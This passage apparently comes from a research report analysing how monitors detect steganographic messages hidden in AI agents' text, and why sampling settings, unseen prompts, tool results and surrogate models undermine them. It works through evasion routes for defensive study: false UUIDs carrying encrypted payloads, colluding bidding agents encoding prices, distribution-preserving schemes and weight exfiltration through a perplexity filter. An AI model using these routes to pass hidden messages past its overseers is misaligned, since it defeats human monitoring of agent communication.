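Classifiers trained on examples handle changes in sampling settings better, within limits. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) trained a detector at some temperatures and tested it at others. The detector lost almost no accuracy, but all the temperatures lay between 0.01 and 1. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) raised the temperature of text that a detector had caught, and 86 of 100 samples passed as human, though very high temperatures made the text suspicious again. Dubois and colleagues trained a classifier on a mixture of all their settings. It was at least 95% accurate on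 each one, but its average accuracy fell to 72% when the human news articles came from a different source. A classifier for hidden text would presumably need innocent examples that match the sender's settings and subject matter.

### Truncation as evidence

Suppose the sender keeps only the two most likely of the four tokens, so A has a probability of 2/3, B has 1/3, and C and D have zero. Innocent text then averages 1.33 bits per token when scored at $T = 1$ without truncation, almost the same as text written at a temperature of 0.5. But at 0.5 the sender still writes C or D about once every 11 tokens, and a 50-token text has less than a 1% chance of containing neither. A detector can therefore tell the two settings apart by checking whether C or D appears.

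If the tester knows that the sender truncates to two tokens, a single C is close to proof that something interfered with the sampling, but a tester who doesn't know the settings can't conclude anything from it.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability is lost when sampling is truncated. On human-written fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles, five open models placed about 8% of their probability outside the 50 most likely tokens, and the human writers chose tokens outside that set about 8% of the time. Human choices fell outside the set 18% of the time with top-k 10 and 4% of the time with top-p 0.95.

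Suppose a tester assumes top-k 50 when the sender uses no truncation. If each token has an 8% chance of falling outside the top 50, an innocent text of 100 tokens has only about one chance in 4,000 of containing no token the tester considers impossible. The rate is probably lower in chat replies, which tend to be more predictable, but a reply of ordinary length would still be likely to contain one. A tester who doesn't know the settings can use the same arithmetic, since a few hundred tokens with none from outside the top 50 strongly suggest truncation. However, hiding software could also be the cause, because software that rounds small probabilities to zero removes rare tokens too.

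Even when the tester knows the settings exactly, one forbidden token isn't quite decisive. When Karvonen and colleagues reran honest Llama replies through the same model with the same settings, 0.04% of the tokens fell outside the allowed set because numerical nondeterminism had pushed borderline tokens across the cutoff. At that rate, an honest reply of 1,000 tokens has about a one in three chance of containing at least one forbidden token. A tester should count these tokens and check how far outside the set they fall, since a token just past the cutoff is much weaker evidence than one ranked 5,000th.

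The stated settings may also be incomplete. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that their generation library's defaults could truncate more strictly than the setting they had chosen. The order of operations matters too, so two operators could report identical settings but sample from different sets of tokens. With the four tokens, a temperature of 0.5 and top-p 0.9, software that applies the temperature first keeps only A and B, because they then have 91% of the probability. Software that truncates first keeps all four, because A, B and C together have only 87.5%.

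### Penalties and settings that change between calls

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Suppose it halves the weight of A once A has been used. The probabilities become 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the average surprisal under the original distribution rises from 1.75 to 2 bits. A higher temperature at that position would have a similar effect, but no single temperature reproduces the penalty, because the penalty depends on which tokens came before. In Dubois and colleagues' formulation, those tokens include the prompt, so a tester who hasn't seen the prompt can't apply the penalty correctly.

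In their experiment, even the mildest penalty they tried, 1.05, raised average perplexity from 38 to 108 and reduced the AUC of Binoculars to 0.07. Penalties can instead make machine text easier for trained classifiers to detect. In *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), all eight versions of a classifier caught more machine text at a 1% false-positive rate when the generator used a repetition penalty. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a related frequency penalty on text from OpenAI's GPT-5. Detectors based on likelihood got noticeably worse as the penalty increased, while scores based on the shape of the next-token distribution changed little.

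Sampling settings can change from one reply to the next, or even within a reply. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) reviews methods that choose a temperature for each prompt, for example a higher one for small talk than for factual questions, and others that choose one for each token. In *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025), extra model components predict both temperature and top-p for each token. An operator who has those components can recompute the settings from the same context, but an outsider has no single temperature to estimate.

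Some providers have instead restricted their users' control over sampling. Anthropic told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the later model ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k values a caller supplies. Anthropic then has fewer settings to record for each request, but its customers can no longer fix the temperature to make a comparison.

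Even an operator's own records of its sampling settings can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues describe an Anthropic bug that stopped the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks. Some English prompts received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. A test based on the configuration file would have scored those replies as highly suspicious, even though their departure from the intended sampling came from a bug and not from hidden text.

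### When the average matches

A change in temperature can also cancel the effect of another change on average surprisal. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to catch providers who serve a cheaper version of a model than they advertise, so they made two such versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, and the other stored the attention cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, in 8 bits. These changes raised average surprisal under the reference model from 0.50 nats to 0.56 and 0.53, respectively. They then lowered the temperature to 0.89 for the first version and 0.96 for the second to bring the average back to the reference level.

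Detectors based on cross-entropy fell to near chance, while a score that used the recorded random seed remained accurate. The near-chance result may partly reflect the scoring rule, which treated only high surprisal as suspicious and assigned an AUC of 0.5 to any measure that came out lower than the reference. After tuning, the averages were 0.46 and 0.48, slightly below the reference, and a two-sided test might have detected the difference with enough text. One of the Qwen models matched more closely, at 0.37 for both tuned versions against 0.38 for the reference.

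Any test that reduces a text to one average has this weakness, because adjusting one setting can restore the average. This could also happen by accident if an operator lowers the temperature for an unrelated reason while something else raises surprisal.

The tuning didn't restore the rest of the distribution. In the 4-bit version, 0.39% of tokens still fell outside the reference's allowed set, about ten times the honest rate. If those tokens occur independently, flagging every 2,000-token sample with four or more of them would catch about 95% of the tuned samples, with a false-positive rate just under 1%. The average didn't reflect these tokens, partly because the researchers excluded tokens with infinite surprisal.

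### Estimating the temperature from the text

If the temperature is unknown, the tester could try to infer it. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, does this by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the temperature that makes the observed text most probable. Let $z_{t,i}$ be the logit of token $i$ at position $t$, and $z_{t,*}$ the logit of the token the sender chose. The log-probability of the text at temperature $T$ is

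$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\frac{z_{t,*}}{T} - \ln\sum_i \exp(z_{t,i}/T)\right]$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives a condition for the best estimate, $\hat T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} z_{t,*} = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_i z_{t,i}\,p_{t,i}(\hat T)$$

The left side is the total of the logits of the tokens the sender chose, and the right side is the expected total under the model at that temperature. Given the logits at each position, the sender's choices affect the estimate only through the left-hand total. Anything that makes the sender choose less likely tokens raises the estimate, so a hidden message that does this has the same effect as a higher sampling temperature.

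A tester who fits the temperature to a suspect text can't then detect a message by checking whether the surprisal exceeds the predicted entropy. The fitted temperature $\hat T$ is defined as the one at which total surprisal equals total predicted entropy, so the two match whatever the text contains. The tester has to look for a message in some feature of the text other than its average surprisal.

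The other feature can be the full distribution of surprisals. Suppose a hiding scheme writes A 45% of the time, B 18.5%, and C and D 18.25% each. Its text averages 1.915 bits per token when scored at $T = 1$. Innocent text written at $T = 1.5$ has the same average, so the tester estimates a temperature of 1.5. But an innocent sender at that temperature would write B about 260 times in 1,000 tokens, while the scheme writes it about 185 times, a shortfall of more than five standard deviations. At 100 tokens the shortfall is only 1.7 standard deviations, so the tester needs a fairly long text. Real text allows more such checks, because a single temperature has to fit both positions with one likely token and positions with many.

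Two existing tests suggest that this extra information is usable. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* used a temperature of 0.5 with no truncation as its reference and tried to detect other settings in two open models. Its rank test, which uses the whole distribution, detected them more reliably than two standard statistical comparisons. *TempTest* (Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall, 2025) looks for the distortion that temperature and truncation cause when the software rescales probabilities at each step, which is separate from average likelihood. Both tests were built to detect sampling settings or machine writing, so a tester looking for hidden text would first have to account for ordinary differences in sampling settings.

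As with any uncertain baseline, knowing the full distribution doesn't help detect a scheme that exactly imitates another temperature an innocent sender might use. If a scheme preserves the sender's own distribution, estimating the temperature from its text gives the true temperature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) lists two schemes, iMEC and Discop, as leaving the distribution unchanged at every step.

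Settings that vary by token also weaken the shape test. A sender that wrote about a quarter of its tokens at a temperature near zero and the rest at a very high temperature would use A, B, C and D in almost exactly the same proportions as the hiding scheme above. That is an implausible way to run a chatbot, but a tester who allows any temperature at any position can't rule it out from the counts.

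Estimates from single texts are also imprecise. In the four-token example at $T = 1$, a 200-token text gives a standard error of about 0.12. Mikhaylovskiy generated ten 200-token texts at each of 25 temperatures from near 0 to 2.4, using small and medium-sized open models with no truncation or penalties. When the same model wrote and scored the text, the estimates were usually close to the true temperature in the middle of the range. They failed at low temperatures, where different settings produce identical text, and drifted at high ones for reasons he couldn't explain. When a different model scored the text, some pairs of models still gave good estimates, some consistently overestimated, and a few showed almost no relation between the estimated and true temperatures.

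Unrecognised truncation also biases the temperature estimate. A tester who assumed no truncation would estimate a temperature of about 0.47 for text written at $T = 1$ with only the top two tokens allowed.

A tester who can query the sender can do better by estimating its sampling settings from its outputs. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) recovered top-k by sending repeated queries and observing which tokens never appeared. This took 700 queries for a k of 30 and 8,000 for a k of 100, or 20,000 when the service also used a temperature of 0.8. Its estimates of top-p were within about 0.004 of the true values. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) concluded that a provider probably can't hide such settings from people who can query its system. These methods assume that the settings stay fixed, but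 the system may have used different settings to write the suspect message than it uses to answer the tester's queries.

In Mikhaylovskiy's experiments, each text began from a single token, so the scoring model had the entire context. But a tester who has only a chatbot's reply would compute every logit without the system prompt, and the estimated temperature would reflect that error as well as any others.

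## How much do unseen prompts and tool results shift the baseline?

A tester can have the sender's exact weights and sampling settings and still use the wrong baseline, because the model's output also depends on what it read. Let $p(x|c)$ be the probability that the model writes text $x$ after reading context $c$. A tester who doesn't know $c$ can at best use the average over all the contexts the sender might have had, weighted by how often each occurs:

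$$p(x) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(x|c)$$

### The cost of an unseen context

The average gives an innocent text a surprisal of $-\log_2 p(x)$, while its surprisal for the model that wrote it was $-\log_2 p(x|c)$. The mean difference, over all contexts and texts, is the mutual information between text and context:

$$I(X;C) = \sum_c p(c)\sum_x p(x|c)\log_2\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}$$

For each context, the inner sum is the KL divergence between the sender's true distribution and the tester's average. The mutual information is therefore the mean penalty, in bits, for not knowing the context. A tester who uses some other fixed reference $Q$ pays more:

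$$\sum_c p(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|c)\,\|\,Q\big) = I(X;C) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,Q\big)$$

*SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) uses the single-text version of this quantity, the pointwise mutual information, which is the text's log-probability with the context minus its log-probability without it. For the earlier reply "The train leaves at noon", it is 19 bits. It can also be negative, as it was for the word "noon" when the timetable gave 14:05 (−6 bits).

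The mutual information between a text and its context can't exceed the entropy of the context. If the tester knows that a sender uses one of 1,000 equally likely system prompts, averaging over them instead of using the right one raises the text's expected surprisal by at most about 10 bits in total, however long the text is. The increase stops growing because the average gives more and more weight to the prompts that fit the words so far. With tool results, the increase can keep growing, because each call can bring in information that nothing earlier in the text predicts.

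A tester with the exact average would not raise too many alarms overall, because the expected surprisal would already account for the variety of contexts. But the false alarms would fall mostly on deployments that handle unusual subjects. If these were a tenth of all deployments, a test with an overall false-positive rate of 5% could flag half of their innocent messages and none from other deployments. The test would also lose power, because the average would allow for unpredictable text in the places where a sender could hide a message.

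In practice, nobody can compute the average, because that would require the probability of every possible prompt and tool result. Testers usually run the model with no prompt instead, but that is itself a context, and seldom the one the sender had.

### An identifier from a tool

Suppose an agent books a delivery, and the booking tool returns a random identifier that the agent must pass on to another agent. Such identifiers are often universally unique identifiers, or UUIDs, which are 128 bits long under the standard *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs)* (Davis, Peabody and Leach, 2024). Version 4, the random kind, uses six bits to record the version and format, which leaves 122 random bits, according to FindDevTools' *The Anatomy of a UUID v4*.

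When the tool result is in the context, the copied identifier is almost completely predictable. If it takes 24 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, the total surprisal is about 0.03 bits. Without the tool result, the surprisal averages at least 122 bits, however good the scoring model is, because the digits are random.

In a 300-token message, 122 bits adds about 0.41 bits per token to the average surprisal. At that length, the surprisal test from the earlier four-token example has a threshold of 0.08 bits per token above normal, so a tester whose baseline ignored identifiers would almost certainly flag this innocent message.

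A hidden payload of 122 encrypted bits in place of the identifier would have the same effect on the score. Encrypted bits look random, so the real and false identifiers have the same distribution to anyone who hasn't seen the tool result, and no test on the text alone can tell them apart. The tester could stop the false alarms by leaving identifiers out of the score, but that would exempt 122 bits per identifier from inspection. An agent that passes on 50 identifiers a day could then send about 760 hidden bytes a day without affecting the test.

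The substitution is obvious when the tool result is visible. The model gave the correct token a probability of 0.999, so any other token has a surprisal of at least about 10 bits, and a simple string comparison would find the mismatch without a language model. The mismatch could still be a copying error. A false identifier may also fail when the recipient looks up the booking, although a colluding recipient would have no reason to report the failure.

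### Documents, other agents and forgotten turns

Many tool results contain some information that the tester can't predict, though few are as random as a UUID. A retrieved document may supply names, figures and turns of phrase. The scoring model may be able to predict a quotation from a famous document, but a passage from a private contract will look surprising throughout. Five unrelated four-digit figures copied from a spreadsheet can have a total surprisal of up to 66 bits if the scoring model doesn't have the file.

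On the procurement platform described earlier, a supplier's agent might calculate its bid from a private cost sheet. A price with five unpredictable digits has up to 16.6 bits of surprisal for the platform's operator. The last two digits account for 6.6 of those bits, and the operator can't tell from their surprisal whether they came from the cost sheet or from an agreement with another bidder.

Messages from other agents are also context. Quotations and answers will surprise a tester who reads only one side of a conversation, but a tester who has the whole conversation can score each message given the earlier ones. An identifier then adds 122 bits of surprisal the first time it appears and almost none when another agent repeats it. If the identifier came from a private tool, the tester still can't explain its first appearance.

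Hidden reasoning causes a different problem, because the model generates it at random. Suppose the reasoning picks one of eight equally good suppliers and the reply names it. The name's surprisal is near zero given the reasoning but 3 bits without it, even for a tester who has every prompt and tool result. The tester can run the model many times and average over the reasoning. This works for eight suppliers, but if the reasoning invented a long project name, those runs would almost never produce the same one.

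Too much context can also mislead a tester. Agent software often drops or summarizes old turns when a conversation becomes too long for the model. If it drops the turn containing the identifier, the model may write a wrong one by mistake. A tester who scores the message with the full history will see very high surprisal at that token, even though the model no longer had the information to get it right. The tester needs the exact input the model received at each step, including any summary that replaced older turns.

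### Experiments with missing prompts

The best-known measurements of this effect come from research on detecting machine-written text. *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) compares Llama 2 7B Chat's summaries of XSum news articles with 200 human-written samples from the same dataset. It tests ten detectors with and without the prompt that produced the machine text. The prompt included the article. The table shows the AUC for five of them.

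| Detector | AUC without prompt | AUC with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| Entropy | 0.330 | 0.978 |
| DetectGPT | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

All ten detectors gained at least 0.12. Log-likelihood, the simplest of them, went from slightly worse than guessing to nearly perfect.

The design probably exaggerates the gain, because Taguchi and colleagues supplied prompts only for machine text and scored human text without one. A summary becomes more predictable when the article is in the scoring model's context, whoever wrote the summary, so the detectors may have been responding partly to the presence of a relevant article. A real tester also couldn't use this procedure, because it requires knowing which texts a machine wrote. A fairer comparison would supply the same article when scoring a human summary and a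 machine summary.

Every detector except Binoculars scored the text with GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model than the one that wrote the summaries. Their scores without the prompt therefore reflect both the missing context and the mismatched model.

The earlier *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used much less context. Models continued XSum articles from their first 30 tokens, and the same model that wrote each continuation scored it. Log-likelihood averaged an AUC of 0.83 and DetectGPT 0.97, whereas both methods fell below 0.5 in the summary experiment without the prompt. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole drop to context, but good results on short continuations don't guarantee good results on text from a long, unseen prompt.

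*C-HAT-BENCH* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models write Chinese texts from prompts at three levels of detail. The least detailed prompts described only the task, the next added the key content, and the most detailed also added rules for the type of writing. No detector had access to the prompts. The AUC for log-likelihood fell from 0.758 with the least detailed prompts to 0.694 with the most detailed, and the AUC for Binoculars fell from 0.867 to 0.752. Adding a human-written example to the most detailed prompts made almost no difference.

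The mutual-information argument predicts this pattern, since a detailed prompt can pass more information into the text. But detailed prompts may also make machine writing more like human writing, which would lower the AUC even if the detectors saw the prompt. *C-ReD* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, similarly reports that simple prompts produce more uniform and predictable text than detailed ones.

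Even a context with no information about the request can change the scores. In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed the same introduction before every text, describing the text as an AI assistant's response to a user's request. This raised the log-probability that four small base models assigned to machine-written text by 0.026 to 0.049 per token, or about 0.04 to 0.07 bits if the logarithms are natural. For human text, the change ranged from −0.048 to +0.021 per token.

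Those numbers are small, but the subtler hiding scheme discussed earlier diverged from ordinary sampling by only 0.0035 nats per token. The generic introduction shifted the average surprisal of machine text by seven to fourteen times that amount. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a shift in average surprisal isn't the same quantity as a KL divergence, but it suggests that omitting a routine system prompt could affect the measurement more than the hidden message does.

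Dimgba and Williams (2026) note in *STEGOGUARD-LM* that success at spotting machine writing doesn't establish success at finding payloads, so the AUC figures don't apply to hidden text. If the innocent and stego texts had the same prompt, removing it makes both look more surprising. This increase varies from one context to another, which makes a small signal hard to detect.

### The capybara problem

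The Binoculars paper illustrates the missing-prompt problem with the request "Write about a capybara astronomer", as Taguchi and colleagues recount. The reply will cover the subject the user asked for, but that subject is unexpected to a scoring model that doesn't see the prompt. A perplexity test for machine writing may therefore attribute the reply to a person, and a perplexity test for hidden text may wrongly flag it.

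Binoculars compensates by dividing the text's surprisal by the amount of surprisal that two related models would expect at the same positions. For a text of $N$ tokens, let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the models' next-token probabilities. The score is

$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log M_1(x_i|x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}M_1(j|x_{<i})\log M_2(j|x_{<i})}$$

Binoculars divides the log-perplexity of the text under the first model by the average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions. This cross-entropy is high when the text so far leaves many continuations open. The method resembles subtracting the predicted entropy, except that it divides and takes its expectation from a second model.

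Suppose an ordinary passage averages 2.0 bits of surprisal per token, against 2.2 expected under the models, for a ratio of 0.91. Suppose the capybara passage averages 3.6 bits, against 3.9 expected, for a ratio of 0.92. A threshold of 3 bits on plain surprisal would separate the two passages, but their ratios are almost identical.

The correction works best after the strange subject has appeared, when the models' predictions can account for the capybara in the preceding text. It doesn't remove the excess surprisal from introducing the subject. If the expected surprisal is about 6 bits at the position where "capybara" first appears and the word's actual surprisal is 17 bits, the 11-bit excess stays in the numerator and adds 0.11 bits per token in a 100-token passage.

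A random identifier, by contrast, raises the numerator and denominator by about the same amount, because once its format is clear from context, the models spread probability across the possible digits. This prevents the false alarm, but it would also prevent an alarm for a payload in the identifier's place.

Binoculars had the highest AUC of the ten detectors in the summary experiment when the prompt was missing, though its newer scoring models may account for part of its lead. Its AUC still fell by 0.12 when Taguchi and colleagues withheld the prompt, and by nearly as much in the Chinese benchmark as the prompts became more detailed. Dividing by the expected surprisal can't recover the specific facts in the prompt.

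### Guessing the prompt

A tester might instead try to reconstruct the missing context. *DPIC* (2023) describes a detector that uses an auxiliary model to produce a guess at the prompt from the text, then generates a new text from that guess and compares it with the original. More recent methods try to recover the prompt itself, usually to show that confidential prompts can leak.

Systems that reconstruct prompts from a model's outputs often recover the gist but seldom the exact words. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained one to do this for Llama 2 7B Chat. It recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly from a single output. Given eight outputs, it recovered only 0.4% of system prompts exactly, although a GPT-4o judge gave its reconstructions of them a fidelity score of 94%. Accuracy generally fell as prompts got longer.

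Methods that use the model's internal scores can do better. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) used next-token probabilities from several steps of generation and in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) recovered natural inputs of up to 17 tokens from logits, but they say that no existing method does this reliably from output text or logits alone. Deployed system prompts can be far longer than 17 tokens, and a tester who has intercepted a message normally has only its text.

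The gist of the prompt may be enough to correct for subject and style. Knowing that the user asked about a capybara astronomer removes most of the surprise from "capybara". But nobody can infer a random identifier from the gist of a booking request. The tester could find it only in the suspect message, and taking it from there creates a new problem.

If the tester guesses the unseen context from the suspect message, the guess can make any message look predictable. For example, the prompt could have been an instruction to repeat the suspect text word for word. Given that prompt, every token is predictable and the surprisal is close to zero, whether or not the text hides anything. A more plausible guess, such as a tool result containing the same 122-bit identifier as the message, would make a false identifier just as predictable.

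Finding a prompt that fits a response does not show that the sender had that prompt. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts text backwards, from a response to the prompt before it. For one response, it can propose several different prompts that all lead the original model to write something similar. Ye and colleagues give a simpler example, in which "3-1" and "1+1" both produce "2".

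The tester can limit the damage by charging each guess for its own improbability. If $\hat c$ is the guessed context, then

$$-\log_2 p(\hat c) - \log_2 p(x|\hat c) \;\ge\; -\log_2 p(x)$$

because $p(\hat c)\,p(x|\hat c)$ is only one of the terms that add up to $p(x)$. A guess that includes a random identifier has to pay 122 bits for it, so the total is no lower than it would have been under the average. Choosing the best prompt from a list of 1,000 equally likely ones can lower a text's surprisal by at most 10 bits compared with averaging over the list. That is too little to excuse the false identifier, though it could hide a very short message.

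Another safeguard is to fix the guess before seeing the suspect text. Bao and colleagues chose their introduction on separate data and used it unchanged. On two scoring models, it raised their detector's AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 over no introduction. In their preliminary trials, prefixes about a recipe or a train journey did slightly worse than random characters. They tried only two of each kind, but the result suggests that a specific wrong context can be worse than a meaningless one.

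The SPADE method of Jiang and colleagues is more flexible. It learns two soft prompts, sets of numbers that the scoring model takes as input in place of words. One makes typical machine text more probable, and the other does the same for human text. The detector classifies a new text by which prompt makes it more probable. On one benchmark, it caught 93% of machine text at a 5% false-positive rate. Training fixes both prompts before the detector scores anything new. If a tester instead fitted a soft prompt to a single suspect message, the prompt could absorb the message along with any hidden content.

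A tester can also base the guess on evidence from outside the suspect text, such as the user's question or other replies from the same deployment. Ye and colleagues reconstructed system prompts by pooling outputs. Pooling could recover standing instructions that affect every reply, but it can't recover what a tool returned on one occasion. The tester needs a record of that tool output, which only someone with access to the agent's inputs could have logged.

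## Can another model stand in when the sender's weights are unknown?

A tester who has every prompt and tool result still needs a model to score the text. If the sender's weights are private, the tester has to use a surrogate model, such as a small general-purpose model, a public model that the sender's developer adapted, or last month's version of the same system. The surrogate's probabilities will differ from the sender's even when the context and sampling settings are right.

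### A small model at the exit

The simplest surrogate is a small language model used to stop thieves from smuggling a larger model's weights out of a data centre. The operator treats all outgoing data as language tokens, scores them with the small model, and blocks or flags anything with a high perplexity. Raw weights would stand out because they look nothing like language. The scoring can happen offline, so it doesn't have to delay replies.

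Weight files are so large that the filter can make many mistakes and still be useful. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and an operator lets 100 megabytes of flagged output through every day, a thief who used all of it would need 20,000 days to steal the weights.

But ordinary language leaves many choices open, and a message can sit in those choices without raising perplexity. An intruder who controls the sampling could send the weights out as normal-looking text. The reply to this objection is that the filter still lowers the rate at which data can leave, and a short calculation supports it. Let $S$ be the distribution of the outgoing text and $Q$ the small model's distribution. The text can't carry more hidden bits per token than its own entropy, and

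$$H(S) = -\sum_x S(x)\log_2 Q(x) - \mathrm{KL}(S\|Q) \;\le\; -\sum_x S(x)\log_2 Q(x)$$

The right-hand side is the average surprisal that the filter measures. If the operator blocks text averaging more than 4 bits per token, the text that passes can carry at most about 4 hidden bits per token. Without a filter, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry 16.6 bits. With the filter, the 2-terabyte file would need about 4 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion.

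This limit holds however badly the small model matches the sender. A worse match makes honest text look more surprising, which only forces the operator to set a higher threshold.

A compressor built on the small model could serve much the same purpose as the filter. It can compress a text to a size almost equal to its total surprisal, so an operator could compress everything and limit the total compressed size. The two measures also work together. The filter sits at the internet connection, which is easier to secure than every machine in the data centre.

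Slowing a leak fourfold helps when the secret is terabytes long, but it hardly matters if two bidding agents want to agree on a five-digit price, because those 17 bits would fit in five tokens. To catch a message that short, or a faint signal across many messages, the tester has to know how the sender normally writes, so the quality of the surrogate is critical.

### How a sender drifts away from its surrogate

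Suppose the tester scores a stego text with the surrogate $Q$. Let $P$ be the sender's own innocent distribution and $\Delta$ the offset from the earlier formula. The average surprisal exceeds the tester's prediction by

$$\Delta + \sum_x \big(P(x) - S(x)\big)\log_2 Q(x)$$

The first term is the harmless difference between sender and surrogate, and the second is the effect of the hidden message. The tester observes only their sum, so an excess of 0.10 bits per token could come from an honest sender with an offset of 0.10, or from a sender with an offset of 0.04 whose hidden message adds 0.06.

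Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, is a common source of the harmless part. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned the open model Llama 3 8B on 1,000 samples of either Wikipedia text or computer code, then compared how each version and the original continued Wikipedia passages. After only 42 training steps, their test could distinguish either version from the original more than half the time. Training on code had changed how the model wrote encyclopaedia prose, so a tester can't assume that a fine-tuned model still matches the public original outside the subject it was fine-tuned on.

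Testers can measure much smaller changes when the provider reveals token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and compared the log-probabilities of the candidates for the first token of the reply. The comparison could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It worked less well on LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. In one small model, an ordinary step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a LoRA step did.

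Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, also moves the baseline. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues described earlier, reducing Llama's weights to 4 bits raised average surprisal by 0.06 nats per token. That is about 17 times the divergence Jiang measured for the subtler hiding scheme, though the two quantities aren't strictly comparable.

Even two copies of a model with the same public name may behave differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of tool use.

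A surrogate can also go out of date without warning. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months in total. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those that declined said it makes changes regularly.

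In a later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only the output text. They looked for prompts where two first tokens are almost tied at a temperature of zero. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the endpoint returns only one of the tokens instead of a mixture. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirms one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model began going to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

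Some changes affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues note that the Anthropic infrastructure bugs of 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A surrogate that matched the unaffected servers exactly would then have been right for most replies and wrong for the rest, and an outsider could not have told them apart.

### Binoculars on hidden text

Binoculars, the two-model ratio described earlier, does not require a copy of the sender's model. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) tested whether this ratio also responds to hidden messages. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote 300 passages of one to six sentences, hiding three bits in each sentence. Two other models, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, scored the texts. Shportko compared each encoded text with a language model's paraphrase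 of it.

| | Encoded | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.649 | 1.338 |
| Standard deviation | 1.230 | 0.728 |
| Lowest score | 0.443 | 0.380 |
| Highest score | 14.649 | 5.595 |

The encoded texts scored higher on average, as Shportko had predicted. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million (paired t-test, t = 5.11). The score fell after paraphrasing in 63.3% of pairs.

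The t-test shows that the average difference is unlikely to be zero. A detector needs the scores of individual encoded texts and paraphrases to be far apart, and they overlap heavily. If the scores followed bell curves with the means and standard deviations in the table, the AUC would be only about 0.59. The real scores are skewed, and one paraphrase scored more than three times the average for encoded texts. With four times as many pairs and the same effect, t would roughly double to 10, but a threshold would classify single texts no better.

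Texts on different subjects get very different scores, and the paired design removes much of that variation by comparing two versions of the same passage. Someone who intercepts a message has only one version and can't make this comparison. Even with both versions, choosing the higher-scoring one as the encoded text would have been wrong in more than a third of cases.

It isn't clear that the hidden message caused the difference, either. Paraphrasing by a language model may make any text more predictable, even without a hidden message. Shportko defines the proposed detection score as the difference between a stego text and its original cover, but the experiment doesn't measure that difference. Comparing against the originals would have been more natural, but it still wouldn't isolate the message's effect, because rewriting also changes the style. A better control would be rewrites by the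 same model, with similar instructions but no message to hide.

The paraphrases still contained some hidden content. A decoder identified the code in 54.8% of their sentences, compared with 95.7% before paraphrasing and 12.5% by guessing. This might have made the measured difference smaller than a comparison with clean text would have shown, so the errors in the design don't all bias the result in the same direction.

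### Does a hidden message make text more complex?

Shportko also offers a theoretical reason to expect higher scores. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. Suppose someone rewrites a cover message $M_1$ as $M_2$, keeping its meaning but adding a payload $\Pi$. The theorem states that

$$K(M_2) \ge K(M_1) + K(\Pi) - O(\log n)$$

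where $n$ is the combined length of the two messages and the last term is a small correction. Any substantial payload would therefore make the message more complex than its cover. Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute in general, but Shportko argues that a good language model should register the increase as extra surprisal.

Even if the theorem were right, it would relate a message to its own cover, whereas a tester has to compare the message with normal output. An innocent sender's reply also contains random bits, because sampling puts them there. At the earlier example's average of 1.75 bits per token, a 100-token reply contains about 175 bits of random choices. If 175 encrypted payload bits replaced those choices, the reply need not be any more complex than an ordinary one.

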